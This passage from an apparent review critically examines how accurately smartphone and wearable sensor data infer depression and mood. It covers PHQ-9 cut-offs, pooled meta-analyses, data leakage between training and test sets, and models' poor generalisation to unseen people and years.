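The choice of cut-off changes what "depressed" means. In *Explainable Prediction from Mobile Sensing Data through LLM-guided Concept Integration* (2026), anyone scoring above 4 belongs to the group that needs follow-up. *FacePsy* (2024), a phone system that analyses facial behaviour, labels two-week periods as depressive episodes when scores are in the mild range, which starts at 5, or higher. Against semistructured interviews, Negeri and colleagues found these results:

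| PHQ-9 cut-off | Miss rate for major depression | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| 5 or more | 2% | 53% |
| 8 or more | 8% | 74% |
| 10 or more | 15% | 85% |
| 15 or more | 48% | 96% |

At a cut-off of 5, nearly half of the people without major depression are labelled depressed. A model that predicts this label well may be detecting mild distress, and its accuracy can't be compared with that of a model tested at a cut-off of 10.

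Negeri and colleagues see no clinical reason to prefer the cut-off with the highest combined sensitivity and specificity, because the right choice depends on how harmful each kind of error is. Researchers who pick whichever cut-off works best in their own sample also tend to overstate accuracy. *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool* (Levis, Bhandari and colleagues, 2024) cites a review of 172 accuracy studies of depression questionnaires, which had a median of about 20 depressed participants. In 76% of the studies, the best cut-off differed from the standard one. With so few cases, a few unusual answers can change which cut-off performs best.

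### Matching a score to the right days

A PHQ-9 score describes two weeks. Suppose a woman has ten bad days and four good ones, and her score is above the cut-off for depression. If researchers label all 14 days as depressed, a model that correctly recognises the four good days will be marked wrong. The 14 days also share a single score, so they provide much less evidence than 14 separate assessments.

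In the student study of momentary self-report, about half of the variation in mood was between students and half was within the same student over time. If daily mood varies in the same proportions, and independently from day to day, one day's mood would correlate at only about 0.73 with the average for the fortnight, even if both were measured perfectly. Moods usually carry over from one day to the next, so the actual correlation may be higher. Averaging over more days helps. In *Evaluating the Modified Patient Health Questionnaire-2 and Insomnia Severity Index-2*, people's morning and evening ratings on two depression items over two weeks correlated at about 0.8 with their PHQ-9 scores.

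Some researchers change the questionnaire to fit the sensor data. *Reliability and construct validity of the modified Finnish version* describes a PHQ-9 that asks about one week, to match the week participants wore an accelerometer. Answers given a week apart correlated at 0.73, but agreed less well for scores between 4 and 8 than for lower or higher scores. Studies that use a cutoff of 5 may therefore classify some people differently from one week to the next, even if their wellbeing hasn't changed.

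Changing the period a question asks about can also change how people interpret the question. Stone and colleagues describe research in which people asked about anger over the past year thought of rare, intense episodes, while those asked about the past week thought of milder, everyday ones. The accuracy figures for the two-week PHQ-9 may therefore not apply to a one-week version, which needs its own validation. Gao and colleagues found eight studies that had adapted an established questionnaire, and none of the eight tested the effect of the changes.

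### Whether sensor data are objective

Because self-reports have these weaknesses, some researchers present sensor data as an objective alternative. Slack and Barclay (2023), in *First-person disavowals of digital phenotyping and epistemic injustice in psychiatry*, quote several examples, including a commission on the future of psychiatry that expected digital phenotyping to provide more "objective behavioural data" than self-reports. The argument is that people forget, answer to please the researcher or hide symptoms they are ashamed of, while a phone keeps recording. If a man says he has been getting out as usual but his phone has not left the house in nine days, the record is at least a reason to ask him about it.

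The philosophers Slack and Barclay object to treating such a record as the authority on how someone is doing. Wellbeing is partly a matter of how life seems to the person living it, and no observer shares that person's knowledge of how it seems. They cite research in which disabled people rate their quality of life only slightly lower than non-disabled people rate their own, while non-disabled people assume that disabled people's quality of life is much lower. Someone who judged a wheelchair user's wellbeing from how far they travel each day could easily make the same mistake.

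The objection is especially serious in psychiatry, where clinicians may treat a patient's disagreement as a symptom. Slack and Barclay describe a young man in a Munich hospital who said he was related to the Soviet leader. His psychiatrist thought this was a delusion, but it was true. Patients who dispute sensor data may find it even harder to convince a clinician who believes the data are objective. Slack and Barclay accept that the data will sometimes be right when the patient is wrong. They conclude that a result should at most prompt a conversation, and never by itself justify detention or treatment against a patient's will.

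"Objective" can describe either the data a device records or the judgment drawn from them. A step count is objective in the sense that the wearer's opinion does not affect it. The judgment that she is depressed comes from a model, and if the model was trained on scores from the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire, it depends on the same self-reports it is supposed to improve on. A study that relies only on those scores cannot show that the model detects symptoms people conceal. To show that, researchers would need a third source, such as a careful interview or a later hospital admission, that agreed with the model's judgments more often than with people's own answers.

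Studies that compare sensor data with self-reports suggest that the two partly measure different things. *Investigating the Reliability of Self-report Data in the Wild* (2021) found that students' engagement in class, as measured by physiological sensors, did not always match the engagement they reported. Gao and colleagues describe another study, by Das Swain and colleagues, in which psychological features were better at predicting the stress people reported, while behavioural signals were better at predicting how long their bodies were in a state of high arousal. Gao and colleagues doubt that arousal inferred from heart rate is a reliable measure of wellbeing, so a mismatch between it and a self-report does not show that the self-report was wrong.

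Sensors can add information about what people remember poorly, such as how much they moved last week, and about periods when they stop answering questions. Slack and Barclay cite a study of 63 people with schizophrenia in which unusual days were more common in the data on movement and social contact than in survey answers, but they note that a broken leg would produce the same pattern. No sensor directly measures loneliness, hopelessness or suicidal thoughts, which is one reason to give a model a diary as well as sensor data, as *PULSE* does.

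The consequences of trusting the data over the person also depend on which way they disagree. If a woman says she is fine and her data look worrying, someone can easily ask her about it. Slack and Barclay also mention the opposite case, in which a patient asks for help at an emergency department during a mental health crisis and staff turn her away because an algorithm rates her need as low. Her request is evidence that she needs help, and normal-looking sleep and step counts are not enough reason to dismiss it.

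## How accurately depression and mood are inferred

Researchers usually start by testing whether depressed people differ on average from other people in some feature, such as how far they travel or how long they spend in bed, and they find small differences. It is harder to use such a difference to judge whether one person is depressed, or to track that person's depression from month to month.

### Movement, sleep and activity

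Terhorst and colleagues pooled correlations between location features and depressive symptoms from 19 studies with 2,930 adults. These between-person correlations show whether people who spend more time at home tend to have more symptoms than people who spend less, but not whether a person's symptoms get worse when they stay home more than usual.

| Feature | Pooled correlation with depressive symptoms | Likely range in a new study |
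|---|---|---|
| Distance travelled | −0.25 | −0.30 to −0.20 |
| Normalised entropy | −0.17 | −0.44 to 0.13 |
| Variance of location | −0.17 | −0.36 to 0.04 |
| Entropy | −0.13 | −0.35 to 0.10 |
| Number of places visited | −0.11 | −0.25 to 0.04 |
| Time at home | 0.10 | −0.09 to 0.27 |

The last column gives the 95% prediction interval, which allows for real differences between studies as well as chance. Distance travelled is the only feature whose interval excludes zero. The interval for time spent at home includes zero, so a new study could find that people who spend more time at home have slightly fewer symptoms.

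Even the correlation for distance accounts for only about 6% of the variation in symptoms. If both measures follow a normal distribution and we pick two people at random, the one who travels less will have the higher symptom score about 58% of the time. The one who spends more time at home will have the higher score 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Some early results were much stronger. An analysis of the 48 *StudentLife* students found a correlation of −0.38 for the number of places visited, compared with −0.11 in the pooled data. Published correlations from small studies are often too strong because researchers are less likely to publish weak results, and Terhorst and colleagues found signs of this for five of the seven features they tested. Distance was an exception, with smaller studies tending to report weaker correlations. Fifteen of the 19 studies also had too few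 participants to detect a correlation of 0.20 reliably, and only three reported how much data was missing for each measure.

The evidence on sleep and activity is broader but also thin. *The Role of Digital Biomarkers in Physiological Signal-Based Depression Assessment* (Lee, Kang and Lee, 2026) reviewed 132 studies with 57,852 participants, but the studies measured such different things that each pooled result rests on only three to eight of them. People with depression spent 32 minutes longer in bed than people without it, took about five minutes longer to fall asleep, and were less active by 0.71 standard deviations.

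Lee and colleagues rated the certainty of all three findings as low. In a new study, the difference in time in bed would probably be between two and 55 minutes, and the difference in time taken to fall asleep between zero and ten minutes. Activity in the depressed group would probably be between 2.18 standard deviations lower and 0.71 higher, so that group could be more active. A five-minute difference in time taken to fall asleep is also small for devices that often mistake lying still for sleep.

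Several popular measures did worse. *Distinguishing Common Digital Phenotyping and Self-Report Parameters for Monitoring and Predicting Depression* (Busshart, Petrovic and colleagues, 2026) lists step count, sleep duration and heart rate variability among the measures that researchers use most often. Lee and colleagues found no significant difference between people with and without depression in steps, total sleep time or the one measure of heart rate variability they could pool. Average sleep time differed by less than three minutes. They suggest the averages are so close because depression makes some people sleep too little and others too much. If so, a model that flags only short sleep would miss the people who sleep too much.

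The results for post-traumatic stress are weaker still. *The relation between passively collected data and PTSD* (Zhu, Sarawgi and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 17 studies with 1,847 participants, nearly all of whom wore motion sensors. Of the 18 features studied, 11 had enough results to pool, and two of those were significantly related to symptoms. People with more severe symptoms spent more time awake after first falling asleep (a correlation of 0.14) and had a smaller contrast between their most and least active hours (−0.10). Total sleep time was almost unrelated to symptoms (0.02). People with post-traumatic stress often avoid places that remind them of the trauma. This is a core symptom and might well show in location data, but the only study that contributed location features had 35 participants.

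The same review cites another meta-analysis of motion-sensor studies that did find less efficient sleep and longer time in bed among people with post-traumatic stress disorder. That analysis compared diagnosed patients with healthy people, while the review correlated sleep with the severity of symptoms. A sleep measure can differ clearly between patients and healthy people even if it is little use for judging the many people in between.

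### Why a group difference can say little about one person

Lee and colleagues' result for activity shows how much people with and without depression can overlap. If activity were normally distributed with the same spread in both groups, and depressed people averaged 0.71 standard deviations lower, about 24% of them would still be more active than the average person without depression. Under the same assumptions, a model that used only activity would have an AUC of 0.69.

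If a developer sets the threshold so that the model correctly clears 80% of people without depression, it will detect 45% of those with depression. Among 1,000 people of whom 100 are depressed, it will flag 225, of whom 45 are depressed, and clear 775, of whom 55 are depressed. A person's chance of being depressed therefore rises from 10% to 20% if the model flags them and falls to 7% if it clears them.

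With 10,000 people in each group, researchers could measure the difference of 0.71 very precisely, but the groups would overlap just as much. Statistical significance shows that the averages differ, but the accuracy of a judgment about one person depends on how far apart the averages are relative to the spread within each group. For one feature to reach 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, the averages would have to be about 2.6 standard deviations apart.

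Researchers try to close this gap by combining features in a model. Thirteen features that each differ by 0.71 would be enough if they were unrelated within each group. But real features are related. For example, someone who spends longer in bed has less time to walk around, so each new feature adds less information than the last.

### What classifiers achieve

Published classifiers nevertheless report accuracy at about that level. *The Performance of Wearable Device–Based Artificial Intelligence in Detecting Depression* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) pooled 14 studies of whether a person is currently depressed. Specificity was 93% and the AUC was 0.96. Sensitivity was 89%, so these models would miss 11 of every 100 depressed people (95% confidence interval 7 to 17). If 20% of the people tested were depressed, 76% of those the models flagged would be depressed, as would 3% of those they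 did not flag.

There are good reasons to doubt that these figures hold in general. If they did, a wristband would detect depression better than the PHQ-9, which has a sensitivity and specificity of 85% against a semistructured interview.

Ten of the 14 studies used the same public dataset, Depresjon, which contains wrist movement data from 23 depressed patients and 32 healthy people. (Liu and colleagues count 11 such studies among the 16 in their full review, but one of the 11 recruited its own group of adolescents.) The review's total of 1,189 patients appears to count these 55 people once for each study that used the dataset.

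Many of the studies also scored stretches of recording instead of people. One divided the data from the 55 participants into 4,125 samples. The highest sensitivity in the review, 99%, came from a study with 3,574 samples from the same dataset. When Jakobsen and colleagues judged each of the 55 people once, their best model had a sensitivity of about 82%, so it missed about four of the 23 patients. Two other models, with sensitivities of 61% and 65%, missed nine and eight. The studies differed in other ways too, so scoring samples instead of people may not explain the whole gap. But it can inflate the result when samples from the same person appear in both the training and test data.

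The comparison with healthy people also made the task easier. In ordinary use, a model must also avoid labelling people as depressed when they are inactive because they are grieving, in pain or caring for a new baby. An earlier review, *Systematic review and meta-analysis of performance of wearable artificial intelligence* (Abd-Alrazaq, AlSaad and colleagues, 2023), found only a few studies that tried to tell depression from other disorders. The specificity of 93% is therefore a poor guide to how many false alarms a doctor would see among patients with mixed complaints.

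Results also varied so much between studies that the average is a poor guide to how a new system will perform. Liu and colleagues report an I² (the share of variation between results that chance does not explain) of 97% for both sensitivity and specificity. They judged that seven of the 16 studies had a high risk of bias in how they tested their models and that the risk was unclear in another three, although their abstract describes the overall risk as low to moderate. They also had to exclude 32 studies, twice as many as they included, because these did not report enough detail to calculate sensitivity and specificity.

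Liu and colleagues conclude that models do better when they use sleep and heart rate as well as activity, and that prospective studies get better results than retrospective ones. But the ten studies that used only activity data were also the only retrospective ones and the only ones that used Depresjon. Both comparisons are therefore between studies that used Depresjon and studies that did not, so they cannot show whether adding a heart rate sensor would help.

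### How picking the best model inflates accuracy

Researchers often try several algorithms on the same data and put the best result in the abstract. Abd-Alrazaq and colleagues made the effect visible by pooling the highest and lowest results separately:

| Pooled result | Sensitivity | Depressed people missed per 100 | Specificity | False alarms per 100 people without depression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
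| Highest results | 87% | 13 | 93% | 7 |
| Lowest results | 61% | 39 | 73% | 27 |

The methods studied miss either 13 or 39 of every 100 depressed people, depending on which results are used. The lowest sensitivity in a single study was zero, meaning that none of the depressed people were identified.

Chance alone can produce much of a gap like this. Suppose ten models each have a true sensitivity of 75%, and a team tests each on a different group of 23 depressed people. On average, the best of the ten will score 88%, although it is no better than the rest. Models tested on the same 23 people tend to make the same mistakes, which reduces the effect but does not remove it. To get an unbiased figure, the team would have to choose its model first and then test it on new people.

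The accuracy of a sensibly chosen model probably lies between the two rows, because some of the lowest results come from worse algorithms. The two pools also draw on partly different studies. More than half of the studies had 55 participants or fewer, so the range can't be narrowed much. Only ten of the 54 studies in the full review left an appropriate interval between recording the sensor data and assessing depression.

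Liu and colleagues included every algorithm that a study reported, so their high average does not come from selecting each study's best result. Even so, their figures are close to the highest results in the 2023 review. Both reviews rely heavily on the Depresjon dataset, which 17 of the studies in the 2023 review used.

Accuracy can also differ widely between symptoms of depression, which a single overall figure does not show. *Behavioral Indicators on a Mobile Sensing Platform Predict Clinically Validated Psychiatric Symptoms* (2017) was a 12-week study of 73 people with at least one symptom of depression or post-traumatic stress. It used clinical interviews as the reference label, which is unusual in this field. The models used calls, texts, travel and voice to infer social connectedness with an AUC of 0.83 and depressed mood with an AUC of 0.74. For fatigue the AUC was 0.56, little better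 than guessing. A phone records calls and texts directly but has no comparable record of tiredness, so the models could easily miss a person whose depression takes the form of exhaustion.

### Tracking change in one person

A model can detect which people are depressed without being able to track one person's better and worse weeks. If a man has always travelled little, a model may use his short distances to correctly place him in a group with more depression, but those distances will not show when he gets worse.

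The two kinds of relationship can run in opposite directions. In Lee and colleagues' review, depressed people spent longer in bed than others, but in Fang and colleagues' study of medical interns, people were in a better mood on days after they had slept longer than usual. Time in bed is not the same as sleep, and the two groups were different. Still, a system that treated every long night as a warning sign could flag interns who were catching up on sleep.

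Terhorst and colleagues found only three studies that measured within-person correlations. One related location features to changes in PHQ-9 scores, one modelled symptoms over time using earlier values, and one analysed each participant's days separately, so the results could not be pooled. The largest, with 290 participants, found stronger correlations within people than between them, which is encouraging for tracking a person's symptoms over time but comes from a single study.

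Studies are also often too short to show depression coming and going. *Artificial intelligence in psychiatry* reports that follow-up in passive sensing studies rarely lasts more than 12 weeks. In *Use of Mobile Sensing Data for Longitudinal Monitoring and Prediction of Depression*, Amin, Schreynemackers and colleagues (2025) cite median durations of three to six months for a depressive episode. They searched for studies that had monitored people diagnosed with depression for at least 12 weeks and found nine.

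Amin and colleagues count one of the nine, the study of medical interns, as able to distinguish between worsening, relapse and recovery, but this is doubtful. They summarize that study only as relating sleep to mood and PHQ-9 scores. The evidence they describe next comes from a different study, in which several sleep features were associated with worse symptoms over the following two weeks. Such an association doesn't show that a system can tell which state a particular patient is in.

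Six of the nine studies reported that sensor data could predict depressive episodes or symptom severity, and four gave accuracies between 81% and 91%. The 91% figure comes from a 12-week study that inferred which people had clinically significant symptoms but did not track those symptoms over time. The study also reported a sensitivity of 98% and a specificity of 93%, which are hard to reconcile with 91% accuracy because accuracy on a single set of judgments always lies between sensitivity and specificity. None of the nine studies tested whether predictions stayed reliable over time.

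The direction of an effect can vary as well. In one of the nine studies, people with lower mood made and received more calls and spoke for longer, while other studies linked depressive symptoms to less contact by phone. Both patterns are plausible because some people withdraw when they feel low and others ring a friend. Relatives relying on a rule that treats fewer calls as a sign of depression would be wrongly reassured when someone called more because they felt low.

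Liu and colleagues pooled two studies of what they call depressive episodes, although one of the studies predicted whether a patient's mood was steady or swinging. The models missed 14% of episodes (a sensitivity of 86%) and raised false alarms in 35% of cases without one (a specificity of 65%). This is much less accurate than detection.

Studies that try to predict later depression need to account for how people felt at the start. *Depressive symptom screening in elderly by passive sensing data* (Adhibai, Kosiyaporn and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 21 studies of older adults. In one, people with inefficient sleep had 1.88 times the odds of depression at follow-up, and those who took a long time to fall asleep or often woke for long periods also had higher odds. All three associations lost statistical significance once the researchers adjusted for the number of depressive symptoms at the start.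 Poor sleep may have been a sign of symptoms people already had, which a short questionnaire could have measured more directly.

### Comparing models with a person's own average

A model that tracks mood should at least do better than a guess that never changes. If a patient usually rates her low mood at 6 out of 20, a program that predicts 6 every day will often be nearly right without any sensor data. A model's error can therefore be small just because the person's mood doesn't vary much.

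Schreynemackers, Leimhofer and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Individual-Level Modeling of Depressive Symptom Severity Using Smartphone and Wearable Data*. They asked 15 adults with recurrent depression to rate two core symptoms every evening for up to a year, on a combined scale from 0 to 20. The participants wore a smartwatch and used an app that recorded calls, app use and other phone activity. For each of the 11 who supplied enough data, the researchers trained separate models on at least 60 days of data and tested them on up to the next 30 days, then repeated this at different points in the year.

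Linear models predicted scores more accurately than the person's own earlier average for eight of the 11 participants. Nonlinear models also did so for eight, though not exactly the same eight. Neither kind helped for two participants. The gains were mostly small. For six of the eight participants they helped, the linear models reduced the average error by less than a quarter of a point on the 20-point scale. The largest reduction was 1.2 points, for a participant whose earlier average predicted later scores very poorly.

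Before the analysis, the researchers decided that a useful model had to explain at least 30% of the variation in symptoms with an average error below one point. No participant's model met both conditions. The researchers then openly replaced this standard with a statistical test of whether the model beat the average. This test showed that the data contained some information about most participants' symptoms.

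Passive data may not account for all of the improvement, because the models also used the date, the number of days since the start and short voice recordings that participants made each day on request. If someone's symptoms slowly improve over the year, a model can learn part of that trend from the date. Schreynemackers and colleagues also found that no type of sensor was the most informative for everyone. Heart rate variability was more useful for some participants and app use for another, so developers cannot rely on one signal to monitor every patient.

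### Mood from hour to hour

Mood changes faster than depression, and some developers want to detect when someone feels bad soon enough to offer help. The average associations between wearable data and mood are tiny. *Associations between wearables vital parameters and self-perceived mood* studied healthy adolescents who wore an Apple Watch and rated their mood from 0 to 10. The predicted rating was 6.22 on a day with 1,000 steps and 6.38 on a day with 10,000. Mood was significantly associated with the adolescents' own ratings of how well they had slept, but not with how long they had slept.

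Results in patients are similar. *Measuring activation during behavioral activation therapy*, a small study of adolescents who had lost interest or pleasure in things, found that only one passive feature, how widely a participant moved around, was related to daily changes in their positive mood. It had no comparable relationship with negative mood.

*Detecting momentary reward and affect with real-time passive digital sensor data* (2026) trained models that combine many features on 195 depressed people and tested them on 50 others. The models did better than chance on 12 of 15 questions about mood, motivation and pleasure. They generally needed at least two hours of data, which limits how quickly a system could respond. Beating chance is a low bar, because a model can do it by learning which people usually feel worse, without detecting when a person feels worse than usual.

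Hammelrath, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing personalized and population-based models for predicting momentary negative affect*, followed 242 outpatients in Berlin who had depression, anxiety or related disorders. Eight times a day for two weeks, the patients reported in a phone app how sad, anxious, irritable or guilty they felt. The researchers used models to predict almost 20,000 of these answers from heart rate, steps, activity and location over the previous two hours. Models adapted to the individual did much better than models that were the same for everyone.

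But the best model was only marginally more accurate than predicting each patient's average every time. Much of the advantage of personal models may therefore come from information about how each patient usually feels, which the researchers got by asking. Hammelrath and colleagues see the purpose of such predictions as offering support when someone's distress rises. Always predicting the average would miss every such rise, and a model that is barely more accurate is likely to miss most of them.

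## Whether results hold for people the model has not seen

A developer who sells a depression detector needs it to work for customers whose data wasn't used to build it. Many published tests don't check this because their training and test data include some of the same people.

### How a model can recognise the person instead of the illness

Suppose four people each carry a phone for ten days. Two are depressed and average about 20 and 14 hours a day at home. The other two are well and average about 17 and 11. Each person's daily total stays within an hour of their own average. A simple model gives each new day the label of the most similar day in its training data.

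If researchers shuffle the 40 days and keep ten for testing, the most similar training day will come from the same person, so the model will copy the right label and score 100%. If they instead hold back all ten days of one person, the model has to rely on the other three people. When they do this for each person in turn, the model gets all four wrong. For example, the hours of the well man who spends 17 hours at home fall between those of two depressed people, so the model labels him depressed. The depressed woman who spends 20 hours at home is most similar to him, so the model labels her well.

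Researchers call this data leakage, because the answers to the test reach the model during training. Saeb, Lonini and colleagues (2017), in *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning*, give a similar example with walking speed and Parkinson's disease. They also measure the effect on real data from 30 people who carried a phone during six activities, such as sitting and climbing stairs. With data from only two people, the model misidentified 2% of the activities when they mixed both people's records across training and testing, and 27% when they trained it on one person and tested it on the other. With all 30 people, the error for unseen people fell to between 7% and 9%, still several times higher than the error with mixed records.

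Saeb and colleagues found that 28 of 62 papers that used phones or wearables to predict clinical outcomes had made the mistake of mixing people's records in this way. Among the papers that reported a usable accuracy, the median error was 5.6% with mixed records and 13.0% when the researchers had kept people separate. The papers studied different problems, so leakage may not account for the whole gap. Other researchers cited both groups of papers about equally often, which suggests they did not trust the leaky results any less.

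*Detecting the impact of subject characteristics on machine learning-based diagnostic applications* (Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues, 2019) presents a test for how much a model relies on recognising people (identity confounding). The researchers shuffled the diagnoses among participants, giving all of one person's records the same diagnosis. The shuffled labels contained no information about the disease, so a model that could not recognise people would have an AUC of about 0.5. On voice recordings from 22 people, half of whom had Parkinson's disease, the typical AUC with shuffled diagnoses was 0.95. The AUC with the true diagnoses was no higher, so the model was mostly recognising voices. On finger-tapping data, the AUC was higher with the true diagnoses than with the shuffled ones, so that model had also learned something about the disease. Recognition became harder as the number of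 people grew.

Phone and wearable data can identify people too. For *GLOBEM Dataset*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) collected phone and Fitbit data from students over four years and trained a simple model to identify which of 705 yearly records a given day came from. The model was right 26% of the time after training on ten days from each record, and 46% after training on 50. Guessing would be right about 0.1% of the time. In a study of movement, *Identifying the signature of prospective motor control in children with autism*, classifiers identified every participant without error.

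Some researchers still defend mixing records. Little argues in *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al* that splitting by person does not fix the underlying problem. Chaibub Neto and colleagues describe one version of this argument, in which a model is trained on a few very different people and the training data may include no one like the test person, so the measured error will be too high. They reply that recruiting more people reduces this problem, and that the problem cannot by itself explain the gap they found. The higher error figure is also more relevant to a new customer, who would be using the model trained on those few people.

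### How one study reached an AUC of 0.99

*Predicting Depression From Smartphone Behavioral Markers Using Machine Learning Methods* (Opoku Asare, Terhorst and colleagues, 2021) reports some of the highest accuracy for phone data. The study used logs of screen, internet and app activity from 629 Android users, who filled in the PHQ-8 depression questionnaire every two weeks. Three kinds of model inferred whether a PHQ-8 score was 10 or more, with AUCs between 0.95 and 0.99.

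The researchers divided the data into ten parts with equal shares of depressed scores and tested on each part in turn. They do not say that they kept each participant's records in a single part. About half of the participants answered more than once, and these people supplied 1,058 of the 1,374 questionnaires, so the training data could often have included other records from the people a model was tested on.

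A second kind of leakage may have mattered more. To deal with missing values, the researchers produced 20 versions of the data with different estimates filled in. They made sure that all records were distinct before training the models, but two versions of the same questionnaire count as distinct if a single estimate differs. The paper's random-guessing baseline suggests that many near-copies remained. Across 10,000 simulations, the accuracy of random guesses had a standard deviation of 0.33 percentage points. With 1,374 records, it should have been almost one point. The smaller value implies roughly 12,000 records, or eight to nine for every questionnaire. If near-copies of a questionnaire were in both the training and the test data, a model could make correct predictions simply by matching them.

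The other results fit this explanation. The three best models were all types that can memorise individual records. Logistic regression, which is much less able to do so, had an AUC of 0.62, about the same as a decision tree given only each person's age group and gender (0.63). Only one of the 22 phone features correlated significantly with depression scores, and the correlation was weak (0.14). Opoku Asare and colleagues instead take the gap between the models as a sign that phone use and depression have a complex, nonlinear relationship. That is possible, but only a test that kept each participant's records entirely in either the training data or the test data could show it. Terhorst and colleagues cite the study's headline figure in the introduction to their review as an example of the potential of phone sensing, without discussing how the data were split.

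### New years, new people and new countries

Even when a model is trained and tested on different people, those people are still similar if they all come from one study. Xu and colleagues built their dataset to test models across studies. It covers 497 students at one US university during a ten-week term in each year from 2018 to 2021. The researchers rebuilt nine published methods for detecting depression and added nine machine-learning methods, most of them designed to transfer between datasets. The task was to tell whether a student's questionnaire showed at least mild symptoms, as 40% to 47% of questionnaires did.

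| Test | Best balanced accuracy of any method | The method that did best on familiar students |
|---|---|---|
| Later weeks from the same students | 0.691 | 0.691 |
| A year left out of training | 0.547 | 0.502 |
| Training before the pandemic and testing after it began, or the reverse | 0.528 | 0.519 |
| The same students in a different year | 0.573 | 0.494 |

Guessing gives 0.5, so the method that did best on familiar students did no better than guessing in a new year. Even with the best result for a new year, an all-clear would offer little reassurance. If sensitivity and specificity were both 55%, a system judging 1,000 students, 400 of whom had symptoms, would miss 180 of the 400 and correctly clear 330 of the other 600. Of the 510 students cleared, 35% would have symptoms (the false omission rate), compared with 40% of all the students.

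These students all attended the same university, and some took part in more than one year, so the test was easier than predicting depression with a product launched in a new city. The pandemic made the test harder, because daily steps fell by nearly half. A model that had learned to associate few steps with depression would have flagged healthy students as depressed when they were following lockdown rules.

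*Depression predictions from GPS-based mobility do not generalize well* (Müller, Chen and colleagues, 2021) compared students with a broader population. Both groups used the same mood-tracking app, which assessed their symptoms over 14 days. The researchers trained and tested models separately in each group, so the study tested whether the method works in a mixed population, not whether a model trained on students works for other people. With GPS features alone, the AUC was 0.82 for 57 students and 0.57 for 5,262 people across the United States. Demographic information alone gave an AUC of 0.59 in the larger group.

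Müller and colleagues trained separate models for groups of similar people, such as women aged 16 to 25, but the average AUC fell to 0.52. Grouping people by how they moved around, or keeping only those with the most GPS data, did not help either. Diversity may therefore not be the main reason for the gap. The students' result could partly be luck. If about half of them had symptoms, chance alone could shift an AUC of 0.82 by about 0.1 in either direction.

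Combining datasets might help because the model is trained on more kinds of people. *Machine learning for passive mental health symptom prediction* (Adler, Wang and colleagues, 2022) pooled the *StudentLife* data with data from 61 patients with schizophrenia or related disorders. The study tested predictions of self-reported stress and sleep quality in people left out of training, using 432 combinations of model settings for each of four tasks. Models trained on both datasets did significantly better than always predicting the average answer in 4% to 20% of the combinations, compared with 2% to 6% for models trained on one. About 5% would pass this test by chance, so there was almost no evidence that the single-dataset models worked on new people. Pooling made it easier to find a useful model, but the best pooled and single-dataset models had similar errors.

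Models that infer mood do just as poorly on people they have not seen. Meegahapola, Droz and colleagues (2022), in *Generalization and Personalization of Mobile Sensing-Based Mood Inference Models*, followed 678 students in eight countries for four weeks in autumn 2020. They collected about 330,000 mood reports, which the models had to classify as negative or not. The average AUC was 0.51 on unseen students from the same country and between 0.46 and 0.55 on students from other countries. Guessing would give 0.5, so the models performed close to chance in both cases.

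### Models trained on much more data

Most of these tests used models trained on tens or hundreds of people. Developers now hope to do better with foundation models, which learn general patterns from a very large dataset and can then be adapted to a particular task with far fewer labelled examples. Erturk, Kamran and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Sensor Data*, trained one on more than 2.5 billion hours of wearable data from 162,000 people and tested it on 57 health tasks. It did well on many of them, especially those driven by behaviour, such as predicting sleep. With so many people in the training data, a new user's routine is less likely to be unlike any the model was trained on. But good results across many health tasks do not show how well a model judges a new person's mood.

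*FemWear* (2026) adapts an open foundation model from the *OpenMHC* project to women's health by training about 239,000 additional parameters. With one fixed split of the data, it improved some predictions about menstruation, symptoms, mood and sleep. The researchers then ran a stricter test that kept the participants used for training separate from those used for testing. They report that the gains held up for the onset of menstruation and for cramps, but do not report this for mood.

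Results from 2026 are somewhat more encouraging. The models in *Detecting momentary reward and affect with real-time passive digital sensor data* beat chance on people left out of training, which is stronger evidence than a test where the same people's records appear in both the training and test data. *OAK-Mind* uses language models instead of other people's labelled sensor data. This is meant to avoid the problem of transferring from one group of people to another, but the method still needs an earlier questionnaire score from the person being assessed.

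### Adapting a model to one person

The main reply to these poor results is that a model doesn't have to work for strangers if it can be trained on each user's data. A service can start with a model trained on other people, ask a new user to report her mood for a few weeks, and then retrain the model with her reports and sensor data added. Using her data this way is not leakage if the service will have those data when it makes a judgment. Saeb and colleagues accept it for predicting a person's later states, provided the test data come from a different time.

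When Meegahapola and colleagues added half of each test student's records to the training data, the average AUC for models trained and tested in the same country rose from 0.51 to 0.85. Models trained in other countries improved only to between 0.66 and 0.73, so personal data did not fully make up for training in a different country.

Half of a student's records included about 240 mood reports on average. A service that needed this many answers would hardly be passive, at least in its first weeks. The researchers also chose the half by student and mood, not by date, so a report from 3 p.m. could be in the training data and one from 4 p.m. the same day in the test data. Moods often last longer than an hour, so predicting these test reports is easier than predicting next week's mood.

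Comparing the result with chance also makes personalisation look better than it is. Suppose one student reports a negative mood 40% of the time and another 5% of the time. A program that ignored the sensor data and always predicted each student's average rate would have an AUC of 0.75 across the two, but it could not tell either student's bad hours from their good ones. Meegahapola and colleagues compared their models with chance (an AUC of 0.5) and not with each student's usual mood, so the study does not show how much of the gain came from the phone data.

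Hammelrath and colleagues and Schreynemackers and colleagues both compared their models with predictions based on each person's own past answers, and the models' gains were mostly small. Schreynemackers and colleagues needed at least 60 days of ratings to train each model, so a user might answer questions for two months and get a model that predicts her ratings little better than her past answers would.

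Personal models may also go out of date. In Xu and colleagues' dataset, models trained on students in one year did little better than guessing when tested on the same students in another year, with a best balanced accuracy of 0.573. A student who has moved out of halls, changed courses or started a job may no longer behave as they did when the model was trained. The service would need a way to detect that the old labels no longer applied, and would then have to ask for new ones.

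When labels are hard to collect, developers can personalise a model without any from the new user. Shen, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Learning-Based Detection of Cognitive Impairment from Passive Smartphone Sensing*, gave more weight to training data from people similar in age, sex and education to the person being judged. They also created extra training examples by swapping similar days. They tested the model on 36 older adults, 12 of whom had cognitive impairment, judging each person with a model trained on the others. The two methods together raised the average precision (roughly, the positive predictive value averaged over different thresholds) from 0.64 to 0.77, where guessing would give about 0.33. With only 12 impaired people, a few changed judgments could account for much of this gain.

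Matching people by similar behaviour has been less useful for predicting mood. Adler and colleagues trained models only on the records that most resembled a new person's sensor data. This improved predictions in only one of their four tasks, which was predicting stress among the patients with schizophrenia. They suggest that people whose phones record similar behaviour may still differ in how that behaviour relates to their mental health.

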